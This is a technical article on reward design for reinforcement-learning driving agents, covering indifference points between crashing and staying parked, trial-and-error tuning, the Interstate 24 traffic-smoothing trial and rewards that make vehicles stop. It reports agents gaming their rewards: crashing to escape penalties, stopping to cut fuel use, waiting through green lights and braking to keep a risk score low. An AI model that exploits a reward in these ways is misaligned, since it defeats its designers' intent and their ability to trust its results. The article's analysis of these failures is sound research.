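(For the LeTS-Drive crash, the article prints −515.71, which is what the formula gives for a crash at zero speed. The table uses the value at the average speed of 1.35 m/s, because the article's later results follow from that one.)

Only the last two formulas give the parked car a higher score than the car that crashes. In most of the others, the crash penalty is much smaller than the reward for progress. The CARLA paper's reward gives 1 point per metre and deducts about 2 points for the crash, nearly all of them because the car ends up outside the lane. CIRL deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, but at 60 km/h it gives 60 points every tenth of a second. The roundabout reward has a collision penalty of 10, which would have to exceed 661.5 for the parked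 car to score higher. In the motion planner's reward, the parked car loses thousands of points for spending six minutes below its target speed.

All nine formulas give the highest return to a safe arrival, and a crash halfway forfeits the rest of the trip's reward, so this ordering doesn't mean that the trained agents would crash on purpose. It matters when the agent has no safe way to drive, for instance because a sensor has failed in thick fog. Under seven of the nine formulas, setting off and crashing halfway would still score higher than staying parked.

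### Working out an indifference point

A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still favor a risky policy. In an example from Knox's lecture, a safe arrival has a reward of 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for parking.

The indifference point is the level of risk at which the two are equal. If p is the probability of arriving safely, it satisfies

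G(parked) = p × G(safe arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return. Rearranging this gives the number of safe trips per crash:

p / (1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(safe arrival) − G(parked)]

Knox and colleagues convert this to a distance by adding half a trip, for the drive that ends in the crash, and multiplying by the length of the route.

Suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 points, spread evenly along the route, a crash carries a penalty of 200, and parking earns 0. A crash halfway through a trip then earns 50 − 200 = −150 points, which 150/100 = 1.5 safe trips would offset. Those trips and the half trip before the crash cover (1.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 20 km, so driving earns more than parking as long as the car averages more than 20 km between crashes.

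When parking earns nothing and the only other reward is for progress, there is a shortcut:

distance between crashes = crash penalty / reward per kilometre

Here, dividing the crash penalty of 200 by the reward of 10 per kilometre gives 20 km. If the designer wants at least 500,000 km between crashes, the penalty has to be 500,000 × 10 = 5 million, or 50,000 times the reward for a complete trip. A penalty this large can also stop an inexperienced agent from driving at all.

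The bound from Thomas and colleagues gave much smaller penalties because these penalties only have to deter crashes that the agent can certainly avoid. The indifference point instead concerns the risk that remains on every trip, even for a careful driver.

The penalty also affects the choice between driving styles. In the example, a crash halfway scores 250 points less than a safe arrival, so switching to a style that gains 1 point raises the expected score only if it adds less than 0.4 percentage points of crash risk. With a penalty of 5 million, the same switch must add less than one crash in about 5 million trips.

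Penalising a car for staying parked means that driving can score better than parking even at a higher crash rate. If parking earned −20 in the example, the indifference point would fall from 20 km to about 16 km between crashes.

### How the published rewards compared with human drivers

For the two formulas that ranked the parked car above the crash, Knox and colleagues calculated indifference points of 0.11 km between crashes for the junction formula and 1.02 km for LeTS-Drive. They compared these with police-reported crash rates for American drivers. They roughly estimated the rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by multiplying that age group's rate by 37. A policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers would be acceptable even under LeTS-Drive's reward, the strictest of the nine. That implies the teenagers drive roughly 2,000 km between crashes.

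The comparison is rough because the junction task covers only about 20 metres, all of it at a place where crashes are common, while human crash rates also include long stretches of easy road. Counting crashes per manoeuvre is fairer. By that measure, the junction reward breaks even at five safe crossings per crash, so a policy could still earn a positive total reward while driving too dangerously to pass a driving test.

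LeTS-Drive's indifference point depends on how long the parked car keeps losing points. The reward gives no points for arriving, so the only reason to drive is to stop losing 1 point per second. Knox and colleagues assume the parked car loses points for 120 seconds. With their method, the indifference point would be 3.2 km between crashes if they assumed 60 seconds, and 0.4 km if they assumed 240. The exact figure is therefore somewhat arbitrary, but it stays far below 2,000 km in both cases. One of the other seven rewards came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues warn against judging it by the standards of real roads.

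Expressing the reward in money would make penalties easier to interpret and remove the need for weights between different units. Knox and colleagues suggest this, though they knew of no learning agent for driving that used it. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure in 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. If each kilometre of travel were worth $1 (an invented value), the reward would break even at one death per 11.6 million km. People who know nothing about reinforcement learning could then judge whether that rate is acceptable.

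The learning algorithm can change the trade-off the designer calculated. Some algorithms clip rewards to a fixed range. In Knox's example, the reward is −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving, and clipping to the range −1 to 1 would make these equal in size. Discounting also changes the trade-off. At ten steps a second with γ = 0.99, a crash five minutes into the trip has almost no effect on the agent's decision whether to set off.

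### Tuning by trial and error

All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had trained an agent, watched the result, adjusted the reward and repeated these steps until they were satisfied. The practice extends beyond driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 reinforcement learning experts about their most recent reward function, and 92% had designed it this way.

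The reward may end up suiting only one learning algorithm and one test. Booth and colleagues studied this risk in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. They trained model-free agents on 5,196 versions of the reward. When they changed the algorithm or its settings, the new ranking of the rewards had little or no correlation with the old one.

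They then asked 30 experts to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Of these experts, 68% overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with a common algorithm, but eventually submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. More than half (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy did badly at the task when food and water were far apart.

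Many of the experts had scored each situation by how good it seemed, without working out what the scores would add up to. One gave 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each number looks reasonable by itself, but if the food is 15 steps from the water, the agent has a 79% chance of becoming thirsty before it gets there. By a rough calculation from the published rules, an agent at the water would then do best to stay there and never eat. Designers of driving rewards can make the same mistake if they think a collision penalty of 10 is large compared with a reward of 5 per step, because two steps of reward cancel the penalty.

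With a model-based agent, the designer may also overfit the reward to errors in the dynamics model. If the model fails to predict some collisions, the designer may raise the collision weight until the agent stops crashing. That weight could then make the car too cautious once the model improves.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may use it to tune a separate shaping reward, which is part of the learning method. They may also revise the reward if watching the agent changes their view of good driving, as long as the revision reflects only that change.

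### Rewards published since the survey

Later reviews have covered more papers, but none seems to have repeated these calculations. Abouelazm and colleagues found many of the same faults in 2024 but did not compare how rewards score a crash and a parked car. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) classified about 100 papers that used CARLA, more than 80% of them model-free, and described their reward formulas. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) sorts rewards by whether designers wrote them as rules or trained a model to produce them. Learned rewards also need checking, because their designers may not know what trade-offs they contain.

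The indifference formula is easy to apply to newer rewards. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and deducts 0.75 for a collision. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for crossing a junction and deducts 50 for a collision. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives 1 for reaching the goal and deducts α + 0.1v for a collision, where v is the speed and α varies at random between 0 and 3 during training. The table counts only these terms and sets the return for parking to 0.

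| Reward | Safe arrival | Crash | Safe trips per crash at the indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* | 100 | −50 | 0.5 |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents* | 1 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| *CorrectionPlanner* | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, with α = 1.5 and v = 10 | 1 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

All four rewards rank a crash below parking, which is better than most of the rewards in the survey, but they still allow far more crashes than would be acceptable on any real road. Including the smaller terms would change some of the figures. For example, the junction reward also deducts points at every step for the squared distance to the destination, which lowers the score for waiting. In *Building reliable sim driving agents*, the run continues after a collision, so a car that hits something once and then arrives earns 0.25, more than a parked car. These agents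 are for simulation, where a crash hurts nobody. The model-based MetaDrive agent of Li, Cao and colleagues has a crash penalty that cancels 40 metres of progress, so the shortcut gives an indifference point of about 40 metres between crashes.

These examples are too few to show what is typical, but they do show that the problem did not end with the papers in the survey. An indifference point also does not predict how often a trained agent will crash. *CorrectionPlanner* collided in only 1.68% of drives in reactive traffic, although its reward would rate driving above parking even at a collision rate of nearly 50%. The reward still favored avoiding crashes, because an agent that crashed lost everything a safe drive would have earned. An indifference point measures how much risk the agent should take under its reward if the alternative is not to drive, and a low crash rate in a simulator does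 not make that level of risk safe.

### Scoring and automating the checks

A preference check gives a simple pass or fail. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn it into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of drives, or pairs of gambles between drives, and the designer counts how often the reward agrees. If there are no ties, the score is

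(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The score runs from −1 to 1. In Knox's lecture example, a person prefers parking to a 10% risk of a crash. The reward agrees with the person on five of the six possible pairs and scores 0.67. The pair it gets wrong would put a dangerous car on the road, so a reward can score fairly high and still have a serious fault. In a study of 11 practitioners on the food-and-water task, the rate at which they picked rewards that trained good policies rose by 41% when they had access to the score.

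Abouelazm and colleagues object that some of the checks are impractical to do by hand for a task as complex as driving, because nobody can list every situation in which a reward formula might encourage bad behaviour. They suggest starting with programs that generate critical traffic scenarios automatically. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) proposes model checking, in which a program explores every state that a formal model of the car and its surroundings can reach. This can show before training that no safe plan exists, for example because the sensors are too inaccurate or the car makes decisions too rarely. Gu also uses formal models of the reward to help design rewards with several objectives. In experiments with an earlier version of the tool, the computing time for an exhaustive search grew exponentially with the length of the drive, which limits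 how much traffic it can cover.

### Unlisted harms and the severity of crashes

All these methods depend on somebody describing the harm. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a robot whose reward depends on the type of terrain. The robot encounters lava, which its designer never considered. The terrain classifier produces a meaningless result, so the reward is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in. A car could have the same problem with a fire hose lying across the road. If the reward has terms only for vehicles, people and kerbs, it does not penalize driving over the hose, and a preference check will find the gap only if the tester thinks of hoses. A dynamics model with no hoses in its training data is unlikely to help either.

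The crash-versus-parked comparison also treats all crashes the same. The human crash rates include only crashes reported to the police, while a simulator may count any contact. A designer might accept one scraped bollard per 50,000 km but only one death per 100 million km. At 10 points per kilometre, the shortcut gives penalties of 500,000 and 1 billion, so no single collision penalty is right for both. The designer has to calculate an indifference point for each kind of harm, and the reward has to depend on which kind occurred.

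A penalty that grows with speed may only partly reflect how severe a collision is. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, with α = 1.5 and speed in metres per second, a collision at 10 m/s has 25 times the energy of one at 2 m/s but only about 1.5 times the penalty.

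## Reward functions that have been used on real vehicles

Most of the rewards described so far have been used only with simulated cars. In November 2022, researchers used learned policies to control the speed of about 100 cars during the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) gives the form of the reward and the earlier versions that failed.

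The agent practised in a simulator built from recorded drives. It used Proximal Policy Optimization, a model-free algorithm that improves a policy directly from experience without learning a dynamics model. The goal was to save fuel, and the safety terms had to keep the agent from doing so by driving dangerously or not driving at all.

### The task and the simulator

In dense traffic, one driver brakes too hard, the next brakes harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels backwards along the road. Every car in the wave burns fuel to regain the speed it lost. A car that leaves a larger gap can slow down gently instead of stopping, which makes it easier for the cars behind to keep moving. The CIRCLES consortium, a group of university researchers working with car makers, wanted to know whether a few such cars could smooth the traffic on a whole highway. In each car, a human driver steered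 and an automated system controlled only the speed.

To build the simulator, the researchers recorded drives in an instrumented car on 14.5 km of the interstate. The first vehicle in the simulation replays a recorded drive, and the controlled car follows it in a single lane, with 24 simulated human drivers behind. A standard car-following formula moves these 24 cars, with settings that make small disturbances grow into waves. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, report that the simulator runs 2,000 steps a second, far faster than a simulation of the whole highway would. A central server gives the controlled car a target speed, calculated partly from traffic data about three minutes old.

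### The reward for controlling acceleration

The consortium developed two kinds of learned controller. The first chooses the car's acceleration directly, between −3 and 1.5 m/s². Its reward at each step is

r = −c₁ × (average fuel use) − c₂ × a² − c₃ × (1 if the gap is out of range, 0 otherwise) − c₄ × (gap / speed)

The fuel term is the average fuel consumption rate of the controlled car and the 24 cars behind it, and a is the controlled car's acceleration. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on this reward in simulation and published the weights. The example penalties in the table use those weights.

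| Term | Purpose | Weight | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fuel use | Save fuel for the whole group | 0.06 | Depends on speed and acceleration |
| Squared acceleration | Comfort, and a second way to save fuel | 0.02 | 0.02 at 1 m/s², 0.18 at 3 m/s² |
| Gap out of range | Avoid unreasonable gaps and reliance on overrides | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Time gap (gap divided by speed) | Discourage large gaps within the range | 0.005 | 0.01 at 2 seconds, 0.03 at 6 seconds |

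The time-gap term applies only when the gap is more than 10 metres and the car is moving faster than 1 m/s. Lichtlé and colleagues chose the weights by grid search, training agents with many combinations of weights and comparing the results. They repeated the training four to eight times for each combination because some runs got stuck with a poor policy.

The reward has no collision penalty. Its only direct safety term is a penalty of 0.6 for a gap below the lower limit, and the same penalty applies to a gap above the upper limit. Driving 10 metres behind another car at 30 m/s therefore incurs the same gap penalty as driving 200 metres behind it, although most people would not rank the two equally. The researchers did not rely on the penalty alone to prevent crashes.

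### Overrides and the adjusted time to collision

Two fixed rules can override the agent. If the gap exceeds 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever is longer, the car accelerates at 1.5 m/s². If an adjusted time to collision falls to six seconds or less, the car brakes at 3 m/s².

Because ordinary time to collision is infinite at equal speeds, Jang and colleagues exaggerate the controlled car's speed:

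adjusted closing speed = own speed × (1 + 4/30) + 1 − speed of the vehicle ahead

If both cars travel at 30 m/s, the adjusted closing speed is 34 + 1 − 30 = 5 m/s. The car must stay more than six seconds from a collision at that speed, so the smallest permitted gap is 30 metres, or one second of travel. The researchers chose the coefficients to give a reasonable gap in this case. The extra 1 m/s keeps some distance between cars that are moving very slowly. The formula gives these limits:

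| Own speed | Speed of vehicle ahead | Smallest permitted gap | Ordinary time to collision at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 6 m | Infinite |
| 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 14 m | Infinite |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 30 m | Infinite |
| 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 90 m | 9 seconds |
| 30 m/s | 0 m/s | 210 m | 7 seconds |

The last row leaves enough room to stop, since braking from 30 m/s at 3 m/s² takes 150 metres. The 30-metre gap in the third row would be too short if the vehicle ahead braked at 8 m/s², because that vehicle would stop within 56 metres, leaving the controlled car 86 metres to stop. Jang and colleagues explain that this override was included to improve training, and that the real cars had many other failsafes.

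An agent may learn to depend on an override. It could follow too closely and leave the braking to the rule, incurring only the 0.18 penalty for hard acceleration. The out-of-range penalty, a safety term in the reward, raises the total penalty for each such step to 0.78, which discourages the agent from relying on the override, a safety device separate from the reward.

### Why stopping saved the most fuel

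Jang and colleagues wanted to maximise the distance that all the vehicles travel per gallon of fuel. Rewarding this directly would give the agent a single reward at the end of each run, which is hard to learn from, so they penalised fuel use at every step instead. They justify the change on the grounds that the two objectives agree if every run covers the same length of road.

Rewarding low fuel use and rewarding good fuel economy can favour different behaviour if every run lasts the same length of time, as in the training that Lichtlé and colleagues describe, where each run lasted 50 seconds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car burns 1.5 grams of fuel a second at 25 m/s and 0.3 grams a second while idling. In 50 seconds, the moving car burns 75 grams and travels 1,250 metres, while the stationary car burns 15 grams and does not move. The stationary car gets the better reward for low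 fuel use despite having the worst possible fuel economy. Including the fuel burned by the cars behind does not fix this, because they have to stop too.

Jang and colleagues call stopping the "degenerate energy-optimal solution". The upper limit on the gap rules it out. Once the vehicle ahead is 120 metres away, a stationary car receives a penalty of 0.6 at every step and the override makes it accelerate. The time-gap penalty would not rule out stopping on its own, because it does not apply below 1 m/s.

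The 120-metre limit on the gap also helps set the trade-off between fuel savings and traffic flow, although it is not one of the reward weights. Lichtlé and colleagues found that larger permitted gaps saved more fuel but usually reduced throughput, the number of cars passing a point per hour. Jang and colleagues describe 120 metres as an arbitrary large value.

### Five versions of the reward

The agent also learned ways to save fuel that were worse than stopping. The table summarises the five versions the researchers report, all tested in simulation.

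| Version | Main features of the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties for the car's own fuel use and squared acceleration | Cars crashed to avoid penalties, and opened large gaps |
| 2 | Added 1 point per step and a penalty for gaps out of range | Crashes and large gaps continued, and most controllers worsened fuel economy |
| 3 | Counted the fuel use of all 25 cars | No crashes or stopping; 20% more miles per gallon for the group, but the car kept the largest gap allowed |
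| 4 | Added a small penalty on the gap | Reasonable gaps and 23% more miles per gallon |
| 5 | Added a penalty for missing the target speed, for a controller that adjusts cruise control | Reasonable gaps and 23% more miles per gallon |

Every step in version 1 had a negative reward, which would explain the crashes if a collision ended the run. Knox and colleagues recommend comparing the return of a crash with that of a safe drive, which would have revealed this problem before training.

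The extra point per step in version 2 works like an alive bonus as long as the penalties add up to less than 1, yet the cars still crashed. Version 3 counted the fuel of the whole group, lengthened the horizon and let the agent observe the earlier speeds of the vehicle ahead. The crashes stopped, but the results do not show which of these changes mattered. The longer horizon may have helped by increasing the future reward that an agent loses by crashing.

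None of the five rewards explicitly penalizes collisions. The researchers eliminated the crashes by other means, then had to add another term because the agent stayed as far back as the rules allowed.

### The controller that drove the cars

In the main test, the agent chose cruise-control settings instead of controlling acceleration directly. Most of the cars were 2023 Nissan Rogues, whose electronics blocked outside commands, so the researchers built a circuit that imitated presses of the cruise-control buttons on the steering wheel. (Lee and colleagues count 97 Rogues in a mixed fleet of 100, while Jang and colleagues count 100 Rogues.) The agent chose a maximum speed and one of three gap settings, roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds. The car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, did the accelerating and braking.

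The reward for this controller was

r = 1 − c₁ × a² − c₂ × (speed − target speed)² − c₃ × (average fuel use) − c₄ × (1 if the gap is out of range, 0 otherwise)

Neither Jang and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues give values for these weights. A diagram in Jang and colleagues' article shows a slightly different formula, which uses the size of the acceleration instead of its square and leaves out the constant 1.

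The main change is to replace the time-gap penalty with a penalty for missing the server's target speed. Because the difference is squared, the penalty for driving 10 m/s below the target is 100 times the penalty for driving 1 m/s below it. Stopping therefore incurs a large penalty whenever the target is high.

This agent could not observe the gap that its reward penalised. The researchers wanted it to suit as many kinds of car as possible, so they gave it only a signal for whether there was a vehicle within about 80 metres. The simulator had the exact gap and could still apply the penalty, but the agent could reduce the penalty only indirectly, by learning which settings usually kept the gap in range.

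On the road, the manufacturer's cruise control and the human driver were therefore mainly responsible for keeping a safe distance. The researchers also limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and then to between 20 and 73 mph, on a highway with a 70 mph speed limit. Because the lowest setting was 20 mph, the agent could not save fuel by stopping the car on the highway, whatever the reward. The car could stop only if the cruise control or the driver braked.

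### Trade-offs in simulation

The deployed controller combined two policies, one for speeds below 60 mph and one for speeds above. The reason is clear from tests of each policy in three kinds of simulated traffic, where it controlled 4% of the cars. The table shows the fuel saved per mile and then the change in average speed, for one of the two versions of the speed planner. Some of the percentages for the combined controller are calculated from the published values.

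| Traffic | Low-speed policy | High-speed policy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free flow | 25.1% fuel, −27.5% speed | 0.0% fuel, +0.3% speed | 0.0% fuel, +0.3% speed |
| Stop-and-go wave | 18.5% fuel, −1.7% speed | −1.4% fuel, +0.2% speed | 17.5% fuel, −2.1% speed |
| Bottleneck | 6.7% fuel, +8.7% speed | 0.9% fuel, +3.2% speed | 2.9% fuel, +9.2% speed |

In free flow there are no waves to smooth, so the low-speed policy saved fuel by slowing all the traffic. Average speed fell from 71.9 to 52.1 mph, which makes a journey take 38% longer. Fuel use per mile fell by 25.1%, which Jang and colleagues present as the gain in fuel economy. The gain in miles per gallon is 34%. The penalty for missing the target speed did not prevent the slowdown, perhaps because its weight was too small or the targets themselves were low.

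In the stop-and-go wave, the same policy saved nearly as much fuel while reducing speed by less than 2%. The fuel term had the intended effect in congestion but a bad one on an open road. The researchers switched policies at 60 mph rather than look for a single set of weights to suit both conditions. In simulation, this kept most of the fuel saving in waves without slowing free-flowing traffic, but saved less fuel at the bottleneck.

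Lee and colleagues describe how the team chose among 12 vehicle controllers and two speed planners by comparing fuel use, speed and throughput. In traffic waves, the team wanted the greatest fuel saving without loss of speed or throughput. At bottlenecks it wanted the greatest throughput, and in free flow it wanted none of the three measures to get worse. Judging controllers by these results instead of by their training reward is good practice, because a high reward could just mean that the agent had found another loophole. None of the three measures covers safety, which the researchers checked separately in simulation and on test drives.

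The acceleration-based controller had a similar trade-off. Lichtlé and colleagues tested it on six recorded drives not used for training. With the controller on 4% of the cars and no lane changes, miles per gallon rose by 4% on a drive with free-flowing traffic and by 20% on one with many waves. On the drive with many waves, the gain fell to 15% when other drivers could move into the gaps, and throughput fell by 5%.

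### Five days on the interstate

The test ran from Monday 14 to Friday 18 November 2022. On Monday, more than 80 cars used their ordinary cruise control while five used the learned controller. Only eight cars drove on Tuesday because of bad weather. More than 80 cars used the learned controller on Wednesday and Thursday, and 100 did on Friday.

Jang and colleagues list the problems they had each day, none of which came from the reward function. On Monday the cruise control responded late to commands, the speed planner sent only default values, and the speed setting jumped to 59 mph when a car came to a stop. The controller was supposed to operate only westbound, where the morning congestion was. At first it determined direction by checking whether the car's latitude was increasing, which failed when a stationary car's GPS position drifted slightly. On Wednesday some eastbound locations registered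 as westbound, and the planner's server was offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday the server responded slowly or not at all. A reward designed in simulation doesn't account for such faults unless the simulator includes them.

The researchers measured the effect on traffic with 276 roadside cameras along 4.2 miles of highway, which recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. They could not know how the traffic would have moved without the controlled cars, and conditions varied too much to compare different days. They therefore compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest controlled car, using data from 7 to 9 a.m. on the last three days. Vehicles close behind a controlled car had lower and less variable speeds than those further back, and burned less fuel per second.

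They also measured the spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic on the Friday, using the determinant of their covariance matrix. The determinant was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. The first value is 29% lower, but the determinant is proportional to the square of the area that the data occupy, so the area is about 16% smaller.

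These results are consistent with smoother traffic but do not prove that the controller caused it. The vehicles close behind were also driving more slowly, which by itself reduces fuel use per second. Jang and colleagues do not report a fuel saving per mile on the road. Controlled cars may also have been closer together in congestion, in which case a vehicle's distance from one would depend partly on traffic conditions. The researchers call their findings preliminary. They analysed speed, acceleration and fuel, but not collisions or near misses, so the test does not show whether the gap penalty made the cars safer.

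Stronger evidence that a single car can calm a traffic wave comes from an earlier closed-track experiment, but the controller did not learn. Jang and colleagues describe how 21 people drove round a circular road until waves formed, and one car then switched to a hand-written rule called FollowerStopper. The variance of speed fell by 50% to 80% and fuel use by 20% to 40%. The rule has no reward function; it slows the car according to the gap and the difference in speed between it and the car ahead, and stops it if the gap is too small.

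### Vehicles that use a learned dynamics model

Researchers have also used model-based methods to fly and drive real vehicles. *Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2024) describes how Abbeel and colleagues estimated a helicopter's dynamics from flight data, then used reinforcement learning to fly manoeuvres such as flips.

BADGR, a wheeled robot from Berkeley, is a closer comparison because its cost terms resemble those for a car. Its reward makes a predicted collision the worst outcome, whereas the Interstate 24 rewards have no collision term, and the vehicles rely on overrides or cruise control to avoid collisions.

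Changing a weight also takes much less computation with BADGR, which needs no retraining. Each training run of the acceleration-based controller took about six hours on 90 processors. Testing one combination of weights took four to eight runs, or roughly 2,200 to 4,300 processor-hours. Correcting a badly chosen safety term by trial and error therefore takes a lot of computation, although the fixed overrides could be adjusted separately.

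The highway task would still have been hard with a learned model. Jang and colleagues point out that a controlled car's actions sometimes take hundreds of steps to affect the traffic measurably, which is tens of seconds at a tenth of a second per step. DreamerV3 predicts only 16 steps ahead and relies on its critic to estimate the rewards after that. A model-based agent would need much longer steps, or a critic that could predict from the first second or two whether a wave would form behind the car. It would also have to predict how two dozen human drivers would respond, and small errors about each driver could add up along the line of cars.

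## Penalties that make a vehicle stop or drive too cautiously

In the traffic-smoothing task, stopping would have saved the most fuel. It is also the easiest way to avoid most safety penalties, since a parked car cannot drive into anything, leave the road or run a red light. If a reward function gives nothing for standing still and subtracts a lot for a crash, an agent that drives poorly gets its highest return by staying still. The agents in the main cases below learned without a dynamics model and drove only in simulators.

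### When standing still earns the most

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a complete trip earns 10 points and staying parked earns 0. A crash happens halfway on average, ends the trip and costs w points. For a driver who crashes on a fraction p of trips,

expected return = 10 × (1 − p) + (5 − w) × p = 10 − (5 + w) × p

Driving earns more than parking only if p is below 10/(5 + w). The table gives the expected return for three drivers.

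| Penalty weight w | Beginner (crashes on 80% of trips) | Improving (20%) | Skilled (2%) | Crash rate above which parking is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 9.8 | None |
| 20 | −10 | 5 | 9.5 | 40% |
| 95 | −70 | −10 | 8 | 10% |
| 995 | −790 | −190 | −10 | 1% |

At a weight of 95, skilled driving is worth 8 points, so it is a better policy than parking. But a beginner gains 70 points by parking, and most learning algorithms change the policy in small steps towards higher returns. The agent may stop driving before it has learned to drive well, and a parked car gives it no experience to learn from. Parking is then a local optimum, meaning it earns more than all similar policies but less than some very different ones.

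With a weight of 995, even the skilled driver should park. This may not be a fault in the reward, because a car that crashes on one trip in 50 should not be on a real road.

Some published penalty weights look small but can still discourage a policy from moving early in training. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for each collision. A car that hits two things on its way to the goal therefore earns 1 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.5, less than a car that never moves.

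An agent that plans with a dynamics model uses the predicted crash rate instead of the real one, so if the model overestimates danger, the agent can stop even when it is able to drive safely. A penalty on the model's uncertainty can have the same effect, and it made the walking robot ANYmal D stand still.

An agent can also drive too cautiously without stopping. *BXRL* (2026) describes a training run in HighJax, a highway simulator. In the first million steps, the agent learned to slow down and keep to the rightmost lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps, the rate was 0.85. The agent then learned to drive faster, even though it hit other vehicles more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the extra penalties. Its early caution didn't last, probably because an agent that drives slowly still meets traffic and can learn from it.

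### Wall penalties in Gran Turismo Sport

Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to drive laps of a racing game as fast as possible. Its task reward was the distance covered along the centre of the track at each step. With no penalty for touching the walls, the agent did not brake for sharp bends and ground along the wall. When the researchers added a fixed penalty, the agent either did not react to it or braked fully and stood still to avoid any risk of contact, depending on the size of the penalty.

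They solved this by making the penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed, and so to its kinetic energy:

r = progress − c × v² while touching a wall

r = progress otherwise

They justify the choice by arguing that the acceleration a car loses when it hits a wall depends on its energy. The formula may also explain why a fixed penalty failed in both directions. *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of wall penalty with c = 0.005. The table compares this penalty with an invented fixed penalty of 2, assuming ten steps a second, progress in metres and speed in metres per second.

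| Speed along the wall | Progress per step | Reward with fixed penalty | Reward with speed-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 m/s | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 m/s | 5 | 3 | −7.5 |

With the fixed penalty, scraping the wall slowly earns less than standing still, which encourages a slow agent early in training to stop. Scraping it at racing speed earns more than standing still, which encourages a fast agent to ignore the wall. The speed-squared penalty reverses this, so an agent early in training can bump into walls at low speed and still earn more than a stationary car.

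The finished agent lapped one track in 75.913 seconds, compared with 76.062 seconds for the fastest of about 52,000 human players. A car on a public road would need a different penalty at low speed, because with c = 0.005, hitting a pedestrian at 2 m/s would subtract 0.02 points per step, a tenth of the reward for progress.

### A reward for low risk that favoured braking

In the racing game, standing still earned nothing and merely avoided a penalty. A safety term can also reward it directly. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors*, trained a controller that watches over an existing driving agent in the CARLA simulator and can override it, for example with emergency braking. They measured danger with a safety threat indicator (STI):

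STI = (safe options on an empty road − safe options in the actual traffic) / safe options on an empty road

The options are places the car could safely reach within three seconds. An STI of 0 means other road users block none of them, and an STI of 1 means they block all of them.

The reward included the term 1 − STI at every step, and this term dominated the others. If the controller held the emergency brake while the surroundings were calm, the STI stayed at or near 0 and the term stayed close to its maximum of 1. Training produced a controller that kept the car stationary. By the formula, a car that drives through traffic with an average STI of 0.3 receives an average of only 0.7 per step from this term, less than it would by braking in a quiet spot.

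The researchers reduced the effect by multiplying the term by a speed factor, which is the distance covered in a step divided by the distance expected on an empty road. A stationary car then earns nothing from it. The reward also had a path-completion term,

(how closely the car's direction matches the direction of the next waypoint) × speed factor

which is largest when the car heads straight for its next waypoint at the expected speed. They had planned a penalty for every intervention as well, to discourage unnecessary braking. A constant penalty made the reward jump whenever the controller stepped in, which hurt learning, so they set it to zero.

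The new terms change the value of an emergency stop. When a car is heading towards its waypoint, neither term can be negative, so at any single step moving earns at least as much reward as stopping, however dangerous the situation. Braking is worthwhile only because a crash would end later reward.

The controller still learned to brake for danger. In 1,000 variations of a scenario in which another car cuts in sharply, the driving agent crashed 565 times without the controller and 128 times with it. The comparison counts only accidents, so it does not measure how much unnecessary braking remained.

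### Waiting at green lights and other side effects

Jaeger and colleagues found a similar problem in the reward of Roach, the driving agent they compared with their own. Part of that reward is for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so the agent sometimes learned to wait through the green phase and collect more reward at the next red. In many training runs the agent eventually stopped doing this, but the finished agents still drove unusually slowly towards green lights.

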